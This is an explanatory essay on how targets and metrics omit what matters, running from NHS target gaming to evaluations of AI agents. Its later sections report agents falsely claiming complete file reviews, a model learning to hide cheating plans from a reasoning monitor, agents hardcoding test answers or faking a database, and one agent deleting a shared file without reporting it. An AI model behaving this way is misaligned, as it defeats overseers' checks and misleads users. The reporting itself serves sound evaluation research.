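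Predictive policing shows how a system can also distort its own record. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and each month a patrol visits one district and discovers ten crimes there. The record starts at 11 crimes in one district and 10 in the other. If the patrol always goes where the record is higher, the totals after three months are 41 and 10. Every entry is a real crime and the software followed the data correctly, but one district now appears to have four times as much crime as the other because the state contains only discovered crimes. Osoba and colleagues cite simulation studies that found runaway feedback loops of this kind.

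### When there is no standard to learn

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) explains why an agent may not be able to learn the right boundary from people's behaviour. Under *normative uncertainty*, the agent doesn't yet know something it needs in order to behave well, but it can learn it. For example, a shop could estimate from customers' choices how much money they would give up for a faster refund. Under *normative indeterminacy*, there is no prior standard or consensus, so the specification is incomplete. If nobody has settled whether a refund agent may pay more to people who push harder, data on what customers accept won't settle it.

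Philosophers who accept epistemicism would dispute the distinction between indeterminacy and uncertainty. They think even a vague word like "heap" has an exact cutoff, and we just don't know how many grains it is. "Fair refund" would then have an exact boundary too, and all indeterminacy would be uncertainty. Dobbe and colleagues connect this view with methods that learn people's preferences, and object that behaviour is sometimes hard to observe, or that observing it would require surveillance. Even if an exact boundary exists, the shop's developers still have to make the boundary judgement they were hoping to avoid, because they have to decide whose behaviour to learn from.

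Dobbe and colleagues propose that developers write a *sociotechnical specification*. Like an ordinary specification, it covers the agent's model, goal, sensors and actions, but it also covers whom the system should serve, what it is for, and how people will evaluate it and hold it accountable. Developers should reopen it when they meet *dissent*, which Dobbe and colleagues define as feedback that lies outside the range of earlier inputs and challenges the basis of the agreement. A rating of one out of five is ordinary feedback, but a letter objecting that the shop shouldn't haggle over damaged goods at all is dissent, which the rating form cannot record.

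Published research often leaves these points open. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, reviewed 281 papers on language technology and labelled what each one tried to align a system to. The most common label was "underspecified", and the papers often didn't define the population whose judgements counted. The count may overstate the problem a little, because the annotators assigned these labels from titles and abstracts, and some papers may be more specific in the main text.

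### Members and values that change

A good specification can still go out of date. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats a person or organisation and the agent that acts for them as one actor. A system is in *value-norm equilibrium* when its norms match the values of its actors. This equilibrium doesn't last, because actors join and leave, their values change, and outside events make norms obsolete. For example, a rule that passengers must wear masks may stay in force after the pandemic that justified it has ended.

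Ajmeri and colleagues propose separate measures of misalignment for each actor, for groups and for the whole system, and of how each changes over time. When misalignment is large enough, the organisation can revise its norms or the actors can reconsider their values. This is a research agenda with no results yet, and they say that nobody has worked out how large the misalignment should be to prompt these changes.

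An equilibrium score would need careful interpretation because it can rise even when the rules stay the same. Suppose ten customers use the refund agent and six think its rules are fair. If the other four give up and shop elsewhere, agreement rises from 60% to 100%. It would also rise if the four stayed and learned to expect less. Ajmeri and colleagues want measures that distinguish people who comply because they have accepted a norm from people who comply because they fear sanctions. A monitor would similarly need to distinguish people who have accepted a norm from people who have given up.

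*Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) argues that people should ask whether an AI system is aligned enough, for whom, and with what downsides, rather than whether it is aligned in the abstract. In economics, a "principal" is someone on whose behalf an agent acts. LaCroix extends the term to people whom the system affects. Misalignment can come from a badly specified objective, from what people can't see, or from conflicts between principals.

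These causes roughly match the ways a good score can mislead. A bad objective may omit a variable, although it may also just have the wrong weights. Hidden information leaves a variable unobserved, and a neglected principal is often someone outside the boundary. LaCroix adds that fixing one cause can make another worse. For example, if the shop starts to consider other customers, its objective becomes more complicated and harder to specify.

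Asking "for whom" is a useful correction to a single score, but it isn't enough. Priya's refund was well aligned for the shop and less so for her, and most people would still want to know whether it was fair. LaCroix would leave such conflicts to institutions that can manage them over time.

But those institutions may have their own partial measures. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) describes how a person's wish for meaningful connection becomes engagement for a recommender system, daily active users for the company, and quarterly revenue for the market. The same could happen to Priya's wish for the shop to keep its word. The agent records a rating, the manager sees cases closed per hour, and investors see a lower cost of returns. A perfectly obedient agent wouldn't help her, because the manager's and investors' measures also leave out what she wanted.

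Edelman and colleagues therefore propose aligning AI systems and institutions at the same time, using *thick models of value* for both. These models record why somebody cares about something and can separate lasting values from passing preferences or addictions. They acknowledge that this work is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations. Their approach would also create a new boundary judgement, since someone has to decide which wishes count as values. That person could record Priya's insistence on the full £80 as a concern for honesty or as a passing irritation.

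### Whether a contested boundary can measure anything

A practical manager might object that if anyone can add a fact to the state or a person to the system, the list of facts and people is never finished, so nobody can calculate a score from it. Nobody can compare this month's score with last month's either if the list has changed in between. A shop that didn't like its score could also keep claiming to discover new facts until the score improved.

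Ulrich partly concedes the point, saying that no method can identify the right boundary. But a measurement only needs a boundary that stays fixed while the measurement takes place. Suppose that in March the shop counts a refund as fair if the customer rates the chat at least four, and 90 out of 100 refunds pass. After complaints, it adds that the refund must match the published terms, and in April 70 out of 100 pass. The agent seems to have got worse. But if the shop has kept the March transcripts, it can apply the new rule to them, and if only 60 of the March refunds pass, the agent has improved.

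Provisional boundaries of this kind need a date, and the shop has to publish the old and new results together. Rescoring works only for facts that somebody recorded at the time.

Another reply is to give each stakeholder a separate score, as Ajmeri and colleagues suggest for actors and groups. Suppose the shop tells its agent to start with higher offers, and the scores change as follows:

| Stakeholder | Before | After |
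|---|---|---|
| Shop | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Customers making claims | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Other customers | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Anyone can see from the separate scores who gained and who lost. With equal weights, the average rises from 0.67 to 0.70, but it stays at 0.725 if the shop's score counts for half and the other two for a quarter each. Separate scores let people postpone the argument about weights, but the shop still has to decide whether to keep the higher offers. Somebody also has to choose who gets a row in the table, which leaves out the payment firm.

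The procedure for revising the list should therefore say who may object, how many objections reopen the list, who decides, and by when. For Ulrich, the choice of a boundary is ultimately a matter of legitimacy, for democratic institutions to decide once people understand what each option leaves out. This can seem to push the problem back a step because, as Ulrich admits, choosing whom to consult is another boundary judgement. The regress is less harmful if people who are left out can object without first being included, for example through a complaints channel open to non-customers.

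The manager's complaint is a good reason to keep the list unchanged during a measurement, but not to keep it forever. The replies work best where somebody has the authority to hold the list fixed for a while. The shop can do that for its own reports. But if Priya sends her own agent to negotiate, and the payment firm's agent joins in, none of the three parties can fix the list for the others.

### Disagreeing about facts, and about which facts matter

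Some disputes need better evidence, and a revision procedure would waste time. If the shop says Priya cracked the lid herself, they disagree about a fact, and a photo taken at delivery might settle it. If the shop accepts the photo but replies that the crack is irrelevant because she agreed to £30, another photo won't help.

One way to tell the two apart is to imagine that everyone has a complete record of what happened. Any remaining disagreement is about which facts matter, or how much. The test isn't perfect, because people rarely collect facts they have already decided are irrelevant. The shop may sincerely believe that its agent treats customers alike but have no figures, because it never thought the comparison was worth making. Someone then has to win the argument about relevance before anyone can check whether the agent does treat customers alike.

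People can also present a choice about relevance as if it were a fact, and Ulrich gives the example of someone saying "I don't think fact B is relevant." Ulrich also argues that people who agree a fact is important but overlook it through lack of knowledge have in effect excluded it from their system. For measurement, it is better to separate these cases because they need different remedies. If everyone agrees that the cracked lid matters but nobody photographed it, the shop needs a camera. If the shop thinks the lid doesn't matter, Priya needs a way to challenge the shop.

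The coal studies ended with the researchers and the National Coal Board disagreeing about what mattered. In 1958, the researchers reported to the Board that self-managing groups in Durham had produced 25% more than a comparable face, with half the accidents, sickness and absence. According to Trist, nobody disputed the results. The Board was closing uneconomic pits and keeping the union behind a national agreement on mechanisation, and it didn't want to encourage anything that might disrupt either effort.

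## Studies of human organizations that met targets while unmeasured results worsened

The National Coal Board ran the pits, so it could decide which results mattered. Four decades later, the British government had similar power over English hospitals. From 2001, it gave every organisation in the National Health Service (NHS) a yearly star rating based on about 50 kinds of targets, a few of which carried the most weight. Managers of organisations that did badly risked public shaming and dismissal.

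Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, examined how hospitals and ambulance services responded to targets. They point out that when a target is reported as met, a ministry can't tell whether all is well. Staff may have neglected unmeasured work, met the target in a way that defeats its purpose, or missed it and altered the figures.

### Ambulance times that bunched at eight minutes

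A target set in 1996 called for ambulance services to reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies (Category A calls) within eight minutes. In 1999–2000, some services managed only 40%. The target became a key part of the star ratings in 2002–03, and by the end of that year even the worst service reported nearly 70%.

Response time was the right thing to ask about, but the ministry saw only the times that the services recorded, not the true times. When times are recorded honestly, the number of calls falls unevenly as response time increases. In some services, the number instead spiked at eight minutes and then dropped suddenly, which suggests that staff had recorded calls that took between eight and nine minutes as taking eight minutes or less. Government inspectors found evidence of such "corrections" in a third of services. *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency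 calls* also draws on an analysis that one of its authors carried out after people had raised concerns.

Recording response times accurately would have fixed only part of the problem. Some services classed fewer than 10% of emergency calls as Category A and others more than 50%, and some patients in urgent need waited behind less serious cases that had been graded higher. There were also strong allegations that services had moved ambulance depots from the countryside into towns. This could raise the percentage of calls that met the target without anyone altering a record, while people in villages waited longer. The target used one figure for each service, so callers' location was an omitted variable.

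### Patients kept outside emergency departments

Hospitals had to deal with emergency patients within four hours. In 2002, 23% of patients spent longer than that in the department, but by the spring of 2004 only 5.3% did, although more people were coming in.

Some hospitals met the four-hour target partly by drafting in extra staff and cancelling operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. Others left patients in ambulances outside until they were confident of seeing them within four hours. Waiting ambulances couldn't answer other calls, which could delay help for other people. Bevan and Hood cite a press report of a teenage boy's death after a two-hour ambulance delay.

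That delay occurred outside the emergency department but inside the NHS, like the coal that the cutters left for the next shift. The queue could also lower the ambulance service's score for reaching people within eight minutes, so a manager responsible for both the department and the ambulance service would have had a reason to stop it.

In 2004–05, the official share of patients seen within four hours was 96%, but only 77% of patients in independent surveys said they were seen within that time. Manipulation may not explain the whole gap, since patients may misremember or count time spent in the ambulance. The survey figure had also risen from 69% two years earlier, so patients seem to have noticed a real improvement.

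### Follow-up appointments at an eye hospital

Bristol Eye Hospital had a waiting-time target for first appointments but none for follow-ups. Public Finance's *NAO will need more funds to audit targets* (2003) reported a parliamentary committee's finding that managers had met the target by cancelling follow-ups, and that 25 people had gone blind or lost some of their sight. That number came from two years of incident forms, and Bevan and Hood think it is probably too low.

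The target didn't measure the delay to follow-ups. People in the hospital saw the harm and filled in forms about it, but the forms didn't affect whether the hospital met its target. The public learned about the harm because an eye surgeon told the committee. In a debate recorded in Hansard (2004), the committee's chair, Tony Wright, complained that newspapers had then inflated the number from tens to thousands. Another member recalled junior and middle-ranking staff in Bristol saying that their seniors were too afraid to challenge the system.

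Data from one hospital with no comparison group can't show how many of the 25 would have lost their sight anyway. *Surveillance of sight loss due to delay in ophthalmic treatment or review* (2017) gives a better idea of the scale. Foot and MacEwen asked senior eye doctors across the UK to report every patient whose sight had clearly deteriorated because the health service had delayed their care. They confirmed 169 cases in a year. The median delay was 22 weeks, and about four in five cases involved a late follow-up. Allowing for unreported cases, they estimated 178 to 260 cases a year.

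By then, patients had a right to treatment within 18 weeks of referral, but there was still no target for follow-ups. Foot and MacEwen thought hospitals were probably putting new patients first as a result, but their study counted injuries and didn't examine how hospitals booked appointments. HSSIB's *Lack of timely monitoring of patients with glaucoma*, an official safety investigation from 2020, concluded that the 18-week target had led hospitals to prioritise new patients, although follow-up patients with glaucoma were at the greatest risk of avoidable sight loss. It also blamed a shortage of appointments and the lower fee that hospitals received for follow-ups.

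By 2020, eye services had a standard for follow-up delays, and officials had asked hospitals to submit the data. Few did, so the previously omitted variable was now on the list but unobserved. According to a response published by HSSIB, data collection was expected to begin in April 2022. University Hospitals Bristol (2019), the trust that runs the eye hospital, still listed preventable sight loss from late follow-ups as a risk, and its staff logged 24 apparent cases of delayed follow-up that year.

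### Health spending as a substitute for illness

Many American hospitals use software to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used program at a large hospital, using data on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. The program gave each patient a risk score. The hospital automatically identified anyone above the 97th percentile for extra care, and asked doctors to consider anyone above the 55th.

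The score predicted how much a patient's care would cost the following year, and by that measure it treated Black and White patients alike. Among the 5% of patients with the highest scores, average costs were $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for White patients, a difference of 26.3%. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for White patients with the same number of illnesses, a gap that Obermeyer and colleagues attribute to barriers such as poverty, distrust and discrimination. A program that predicted spending accurately would therefore underestimate how ill Black patients were, and an auditor who compared scores with spending would find almost nothing wrong.

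The program used diagnoses as inputs but did not predict illness. Obermeyer and colleagues trained several new versions on data the hospital already had and compared the highest-scoring 3% of patients under each. Black patients made up 14.1% of this group when the program predicted spending and 26.7% when it predicted chronic illnesses that would flare up that year. The illness version was somewhat worse at forecasting spending, since the patients it chose accounted for 12.1% of all costs instead of 16.5%.

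The study's better-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. This comes from a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, until Black and White patients at the cutoff were equally ill. The simulation used illnesses that hospitals could not have known about in advance, so 26.7% is a better guide to what changing the predicted variable would achieve. The number of illnesses is also an imperfect measure of health, because people who rarely see a doctor get fewer diagnoses.

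Doctors made most of the enrolment decisions, so they could in principle have corrected for the score's bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black, compared with 18.3% if the hospital had chosen at random among patients with similar scores. Obermeyer and colleagues say that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If the hospital had chosen the patients with the most predicted illnesses at each level of risk, 26.9% of those enrolled would have been Black.

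### Heart attacks in hospitals that competed for contracts

*Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) had a better comparison group than the studies of star ratings. In 1991, the government introduced an "internal market" in which NHS hospitals competed for contracts, mainly on price. Buyers could see how long patients waited but had little other information about quality.

Propper and colleagues found that competition between hospitals reduced waiting times but raised the death rate after heart attacks, which they used as their own measure of quality. Competition was stronger for hospitals with several rivals within a 30-minute drive, which were typically in cities. City hospitals differ from rural ones in many other ways, but the government also changed its policy over time. It promoted competition until 1995, played it down in 1996 and 1997, and then discouraged it.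 The gap in death rates followed these changes, which it wouldn't have done if city hospitals had simply always been worse at treating heart attacks. Propper and colleagues concluded that hospitals had let quality slip where nobody was measuring it.

Buyers presumably cared whether patients survived, so survival was an unobserved variable for them. Deaths from one condition are an important but partial measure of a hospital's quality. The result doesn't apply to all competition. After 2006, when patients could choose their hospital, heart attack deaths fell faster in more competitive areas.

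### A four-hour target that saved lives

The emergency target that led some hospitals to keep patients in ambulances also seems to have saved lives. From 2004, hospitals had to discharge, admit or transfer 98% of patients within four hours, a threshold later lowered to 95%, according to the NBER research summary *The Effect of Wait Time Targets in Emergency Departments*. In *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023) estimated the target's effect from the unusual number of patients whose visits ended just before the deadline. The target shortened affected patients' visits by 21 minutes. It also led doctors to give more intensive treatment and admit more people, and mortality fell by 14%.

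Mortality wasn't part of the target, so it was an omitted variable, and it improved. In an earlier version of the paper, Gruber and colleagues argue that shorter waits, rather than extra admissions, saved lives. Mortality fell most in the groups of patients whose waits fell most, though they acknowledged on VoxEU, an economics site, that this comparison doesn't prove causation.

A spike just before a deadline can therefore mean that staff altered the times, as in the ambulance services, or that they worked faster. An independent measure such as deaths helps distinguish the two. The target may also have worked better than the one at the Bristol eye hospital because speed and survival went together. At the eye hospital, appointments for new patients took time that existing patients needed, the kind of conflict between tasks that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model describes.

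Waits for planned operations are a more mixed case. In March 2003, almost nobody in England had waited more than 12 months. In Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no star ratings, 10%, 16% and 22% of patients had waited that long. Some English figures were false. Auditors found that nine NHS organisations had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 records. Very long waits probably did become rarer, but *Space, place and (waiting) time* reports that hospitals did little more work overall and met the targets by treating people who had waited longest ahead of more urgent patients.

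Even so, Wright told Parliament that almost none of the committee's witnesses wanted to abolish targets. The chief constable of Thames Valley Police said that a robbery target had "completely energised the organisation".

### What carries over to AI agents

The spending algorithm shows that these failures don't require fear or ambition. Its scores left out many of the sickest patients because its developers had designed it to predict spending instead of illness. An agent booking appointments for an eye clinic, with a target only for new patients, would face the same tradeoff as the managers in Bristol. Just as a hospital can count a trolley in a hallway as a bed, an agent can pass a test without doing the work the test is meant to check.

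Professional conscience may not carry over from human organisations to AI agents. Bevan and Hood describe a range of behaviour, from organisations that volunteer their own failures to people who hide what they are doing. St George's, an NHS trust, suspended its own heart and lung transplants after two runs of bad results. Four of the nine organisations that adjusted their waiting lists found the problem themselves. Bevan and Hood note that inspectors of nursing homes in the United States and Australia nearly always get a useful tip-off from a member of staff during a visit. Developers can train an agent to report problems, but replacing the booking clerks with an agent would still remove some of the people who might have noticed the cancelled appointments.

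Bevan and Hood also argue that honest organisations learn to game targets when they see others gain from it. A developer who keeps whichever version of an agent scores best could similarly make gaming more common, even if no version learns from another.

An AI agent's speed makes the damage harder to catch in time. An agent could rearrange a year of eye appointments in an afternoon, while patients would lose their sight over months. Someone monitoring the bookings could reverse the change before most of the harm occurred, but incident forms would arrive too late for that.

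When many organisations use the same AI agent, inspectors may lose the comparison that reveals cheating. They could recognise a suspicious spike in some ambulance services' records partly because other services' records looked ordinary. If every service used the same agent and it altered times in the same way, all the graphs might have the spike. Organisations that use the same tool also share any error in its choice of variable. By industry estimates, American health organisations apply tools like the spending algorithm to about 200 million people a year.

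Agents may also find more gaps than managers do. Wright quoted the head of the civil service on a target to increase the number of farmland birds, which officials could have met most easily by breeding birds in cages and releasing them. A person would probably see that this defeats the purpose. An agent that can try thousands of plans is more likely to find such a shortcut, and if it is scored only on the number of birds, it has no reason to reject the shortcut.

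Bevan and Hood recommend random inspections and some uncertainty about exactly what inspectors will measure. They discuss Harold Shipman, a family doctor who killed at least 215 patients. A statistical test on old records would have identified him in 1988, but they expect he would have kept his numbers below the threshold if he had known about the test. An AI agent that can find out how its monitor works could do the same.

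Agents are easier to experiment on than human organizations. A developer can give identical copies of an agent the same task under different measures and check what each copy did, but nobody can rerun the English health service with a target for follow-up appointments.

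## Controlled tests that check agents against the final state

Copies of an agent are comparable only if they all start from the same state. In a state-based test, the tester fixes the starting records or files, lets the agent work on them, and compares the final state with what the task required.

Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job* gives the example of a hotel guest who wants a quiet room, away from the elevators and ice machines. At the start, the booking lists no special requests and the guest's support ticket is open. To pass, the agent must add the request to the booking and mark the ticket as solved with the right resolution code.

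For each run, the test software creates a private copy of the hotel's records and gives the agent tools to read and change it. A second language model plays the guest, who reveals the booking reference only if the agent asks for it. When the conversation ends, the software computes a hash of the whole database, a short code that changes if any record changes, and compares it with the hash of the required database. It then deletes the copy, so the next run starts from the original records.

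Suppose four agents handle this request, and each tells the guest that the request is on the booking. A grader that relies on the agents' reports would pass all four. Another grader might look for four tool calls in a fixed order: read the booking, read the guest's profile, change the booking, update the ticket. The grades could then be:

| What the agent did | Grade from its report | Grade from its tool calls | Grade from the final state |
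|---|---|---|---|
| Changed nothing | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| Made the four calls, but on another guest's booking | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Made the four calls, but also removed the guest's breakfast | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Skipped the profile and made both changes correctly | Pass | Fail | Pass |

The agent in the last row did nothing wrong, since it didn't need the profile. Microsoft therefore uses tool calls mainly to explain why a run passed or failed. Some requirements, such as telling the guest that the request depends on availability, have no field in the database. For those, a language model answers one narrow yes-or-no question about the agent's reply.

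As in Noriega and Plaza's water simulation, the tester can read every record, including those the agent never sees.

### Runs that looked finished

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) presents 507 tasks of this kind for ThinkingBox, Microsoft's test software. The tasks take place in five invented organisations: a shop, a hotel group, a car insurer, and the internal help desks of a bank and a consulting firm. The researchers ran each of 18 models 20 times on every task. The best, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, passed 66.5% of its runs.

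They then checked how many failures a less thorough grader would have accepted. Across 12 of the models, 79,853 of 121,680 runs failed. In 84.9% of the failed runs, the agent ended the conversation normally. In 80.9%, it had also used a tool that changes records, and in 67.2%, the last tool reply also contained no error.

These percentages cover only failed runs, but a grader would also judge successful ones. The 67.2% amounts to 53,697 failed runs that looked finished. Even if all 41,827 successful runs also looked finished, 56% of the runs this grader accepted would have been failures. That share is so high partly because some of the 12 models are weak. Claude Opus 5 fails about a third of its runs, so on the same assumption, failures could make up no more than about a third of its accepted runs.

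The database had a wrong value in a field in 77.6% of the failed runs, lacked a required change in 25.4%, and had an unwanted extra change in 43.3%. Some runs had more than one of these problems.

In many failures, the agent never recovered from a tool error or an unsuccessful lookup. In one run, an employee of the invented bank had read-only access to an admin panel and asked for write access. The tool for granting access returned an error because the employee already had access to the panel, and the agent never completed the upgrade. Li and colleagues put about 80% of failures in this category, and only 10% in the category where the agent used its tools successfully but made the wrong change. But they gave each failure one label and checked for tool trouble first, so agents probably made wrong changes in more than 10% of failures.

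Repeating each task 20 times also revealed differences that an average conceals:

| Model | Runs passed | Tasks passed all 20 times | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 241 | 106 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 58.3% | 231 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 (Moonshot AI) | 57.4% | 68 | 31 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same average score. But on most tasks GPT-6 Astra either passes every time or fails every time, whereas Kimi-K3 passes nearly every task sometimes but few of them every time. A hotel that tested Kimi-K3 once on each kind of request would learn little about which requests it could safely leave to the agent.

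In 477 of the 507 tasks, ThinkingBox's own state also leaves out what the agent tells the customer, so the grade ignores it. An agent could pass by cancelling the right car insurance policy even if it told the customer that the policy was still in force. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and accept it because grading every message with a language model would make the results less consistent.

The omission matters more when developers use the grade for training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller model, using the state check's result as the reward, and its pass rate rose from 51.7% to 60.8%. In those 477 tasks, the reward was the same whether or not the agent described the outcome accurately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's argument implies that such training could make the agent's descriptions less accurate if that made the required changes easier.

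Each task also has a single correct end state. The researchers excluded requests with several defensible outcomes, so a dispute like Priya's over her refund couldn't appear.

The simulated customers may cause some of the failures. In an audit, two language models flagged at least one unsupported customer statement in 9.8% of 9,157 conversations in which the simulated customer sent follow-up messages. The true share is probably lower, because human reviewers agreed with these flags much less often than they agreed that unflagged messages were sound.

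### Reviews that skipped files

Some jobs leave no trace in the final state. If an agent has to read 40 files and report any problems, the files will be the same afterwards whether it read all of them or none. The tester needs a record of what the agent did, so the state has to include some history.

In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) built OverclaimBench around this kind of work. They gave 12 agents five review jobs, such as vetting a set of mathematical proofs and auditing the security of a billing service. Each agent was assigned each job 20 times, but Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three jobs that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. Every model could take in all the files for a job at once. In the instructions, they also asked each agent to explain how it had scoped its review.

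The researchers counted a file as touched if a tool had returned at least one line that appeared only in that file. Even by this lenient measure, agents left at least one file untouched in 774 runs, or 67.9%. What they told the user about it varied:

| Report on an incomplete review | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Didn't mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
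| Admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falls into either of the top two rows. Among incomplete reviews, the share of misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents reported 83.2% of the defects for which they had read all the relevant lines, and 1.8% of the rest. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed 76.8%, but their users knew that the remaining files still needed review.

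These percentages combine easy and hard jobs, so skipped files don't explain all the differences. For example, admissions were more common in the proof review, where the defects were generally harder to find.

An agent can also touch a file without reading all of it. In 17.8% of the runs that touched every file, the agent read less than half of the lines. A company that considered a review complete when all files had been touched would accept these runs.

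In a further experiment, the researchers told six of the models to delegate parts of the work to subagents, which are helper agents that the main agent starts. This led to more complete reviews. But when a review was incomplete, the final report was misleading in 83% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

Smyth and colleagues designed the jobs to require thorough reading because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. The rates therefore apply to long, tedious reviews, not to everything agents do. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentation of success in about 2% of them. The two results are compatible, since many of the coding sessions may have been easier, and failing to report a skipped file might not count as severe.

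Training may cause misleading reports by rewarding convincing ones, as in Lang and colleagues' model of raters who see only a log. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed false claims by its earlier model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI then trained o3 on impossible tasks and rewarded it for admitting failure. The three GPT-5.6 models, released later, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of incomplete reviews, though the figure might have been higher without the training.

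Penalties can also hide evidence of cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model whenever its written reasoning revealed a plan to cheat on coding tasks. Under strong pressure from this penalty, the model learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning but still often cheated.

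### A fast database that stopped storing data

*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that had to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name, called a key, and returns it on request. The agent's version was about six times as fast and passed every correctness test, but it no longer stored the data.

The test had generated its values from a seed, a starting number from which a program can reproduce the same sequence. The agent's version kept the seed and calculated each value when the test requested it. For a simpler example, suppose a test saves 7 under key 1, 14 under key 2 and 21 under key 3. A program that multiplies the key by seven will return every value correctly. If a customer then saves a phone number under key 3, the program will return 21 instead of the phone number.

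As long as the test used these values, the fake store gave the same replies as a working one.

Krentsel and colleagues use the example to distinguish two gaps. The *requirement gap* is the difference between what people want and what they have written down. Nobody had written that a store must keep whatever values its users supply, and the researchers admit that they hadn't thought to either. The *model gap* is the difference between the conditions in the test and those in the real world, where values are not predictable. ("Model" here means a description of those conditions, not an AI model.)

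The requirements didn't mention whether the store had kept the data, so this was an omitted variable. Adding it to the requirements would only have made it an unobserved variable, because the test still couldn't detect it. The testers also had to use unpredictable values to detect it.

A test can have an incomplete objective or unrealistic conditions without having both problems. Krentsel and colleagues describe an optimiser for a mixture-of-experts model, an AI model made of many parts, called experts, only some of which handle each input. The optimiser had to balance the work among the experts, and it improved its score by sending no work to some of them. More realistic test conditions wouldn't have helped, because the objective didn't require every expert to be used. In *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, Lorica (2026) points out that trained nurses alone can't adequately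 test a medical device meant for patients. Such a test would be unrealistic even if the requirements for the device were perfect.

A third gap, the *evaluation gap*, occurs when a test accepts something that breaks a written requirement under the test's own conditions, usually because the test doesn't cover every case. A formal proof can close this gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally certify that the other two gaps are closed, because that would require showing that nothing important is missing from the requirements or the description of the world.

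They allow exceptions for tightly limited problems. An 8-bit adder is a circuit that adds two numbers between 0 and 255 and starts again from 0 after 255. It has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs, so an engineer can check them all. But if somebody also cares how much power the circuit uses, checking every sum no longer covers everything they care about.

Having more agents review the work may not help much. Reviewers with the same requirements and the same test would probably catch an ordinary bug, but they could all overlook the missing storage requirement.

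### Errors in the tests

Some omissions are mistakes by the testers. Zhu and colleagues audited agent benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) and found that empty responses could count as success. Final-state checks are prone to this because the right response to an ineligible request may be to change nothing. If a customer asks for a refund that the shop's policy forbids, an agent that refuses and an agent that crashes immediately both leave the database unchanged. Li and colleagues guarded against this by requiring their checks to reject an agent that did nothing.

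SWE-bench Verified was a widely used coding benchmark in which agents repaired real software and tests checked whether each repair worked. Its creators had removed tasks with vague descriptions and tasks whose tests rejected valid repairs. But according to an audit that Krentsel and colleagues cite, 7.8% of the repairs the benchmark accepted failed the software developers' own tests. OpenAI released the benchmark in August 2024 and retired it in February 2026 (Ganhotra, 2026, *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*). Ganhotra wants every leaderboard to publish its audit results, any hidden requirements its tests assume, and a second score on a cleaner subset of tasks.

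Agents can also fit their work to the tests they can see. The Brief's *Do coding agents actually work or just trick the tests?* (2026) summarises SpecBench, a set of 30 programming tasks ranging from small parsers to operating-system kernels. Every leading model scored near the maximum on the visible tests but failed hidden tests that imitated real use. One agent wrote 2,900 lines of code that just stored the right answer to each visible test. Hidden tests catch this if they differ enough from the visible ones.

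### Changes that nobody requested

Early tests of side effects used tiny simulated worlds. In one from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), an agent has to reach a goal on a grid, but a box blocks its way. The shortest route pushes the box into a corner, where it gets stuck, while a slightly longer route leaves it movable. The agent's reward depends only on reaching the goal quickly, but the researchers' separate score also accounts for the box.

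The researchers had to know in advance that the box mattered. Comparing whole databases requires less foresight, because it catches any change to any record, even one that nobody thought to forbid. In Li and colleagues' analysis of 12 models, 34,575 runs (28% of the total) contained an unwanted extra change, such as a duplicate record or an edit to an unrelated one.

The method works well when the correct final database is known exactly. It is harder to apply to an agent that tidies a shared computer, because many results would be acceptable. A tester can instead set up specific situations that might lead the agent to act wrongly, and count how often it does.

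The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, takes this approach. It reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026) explains in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary, and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

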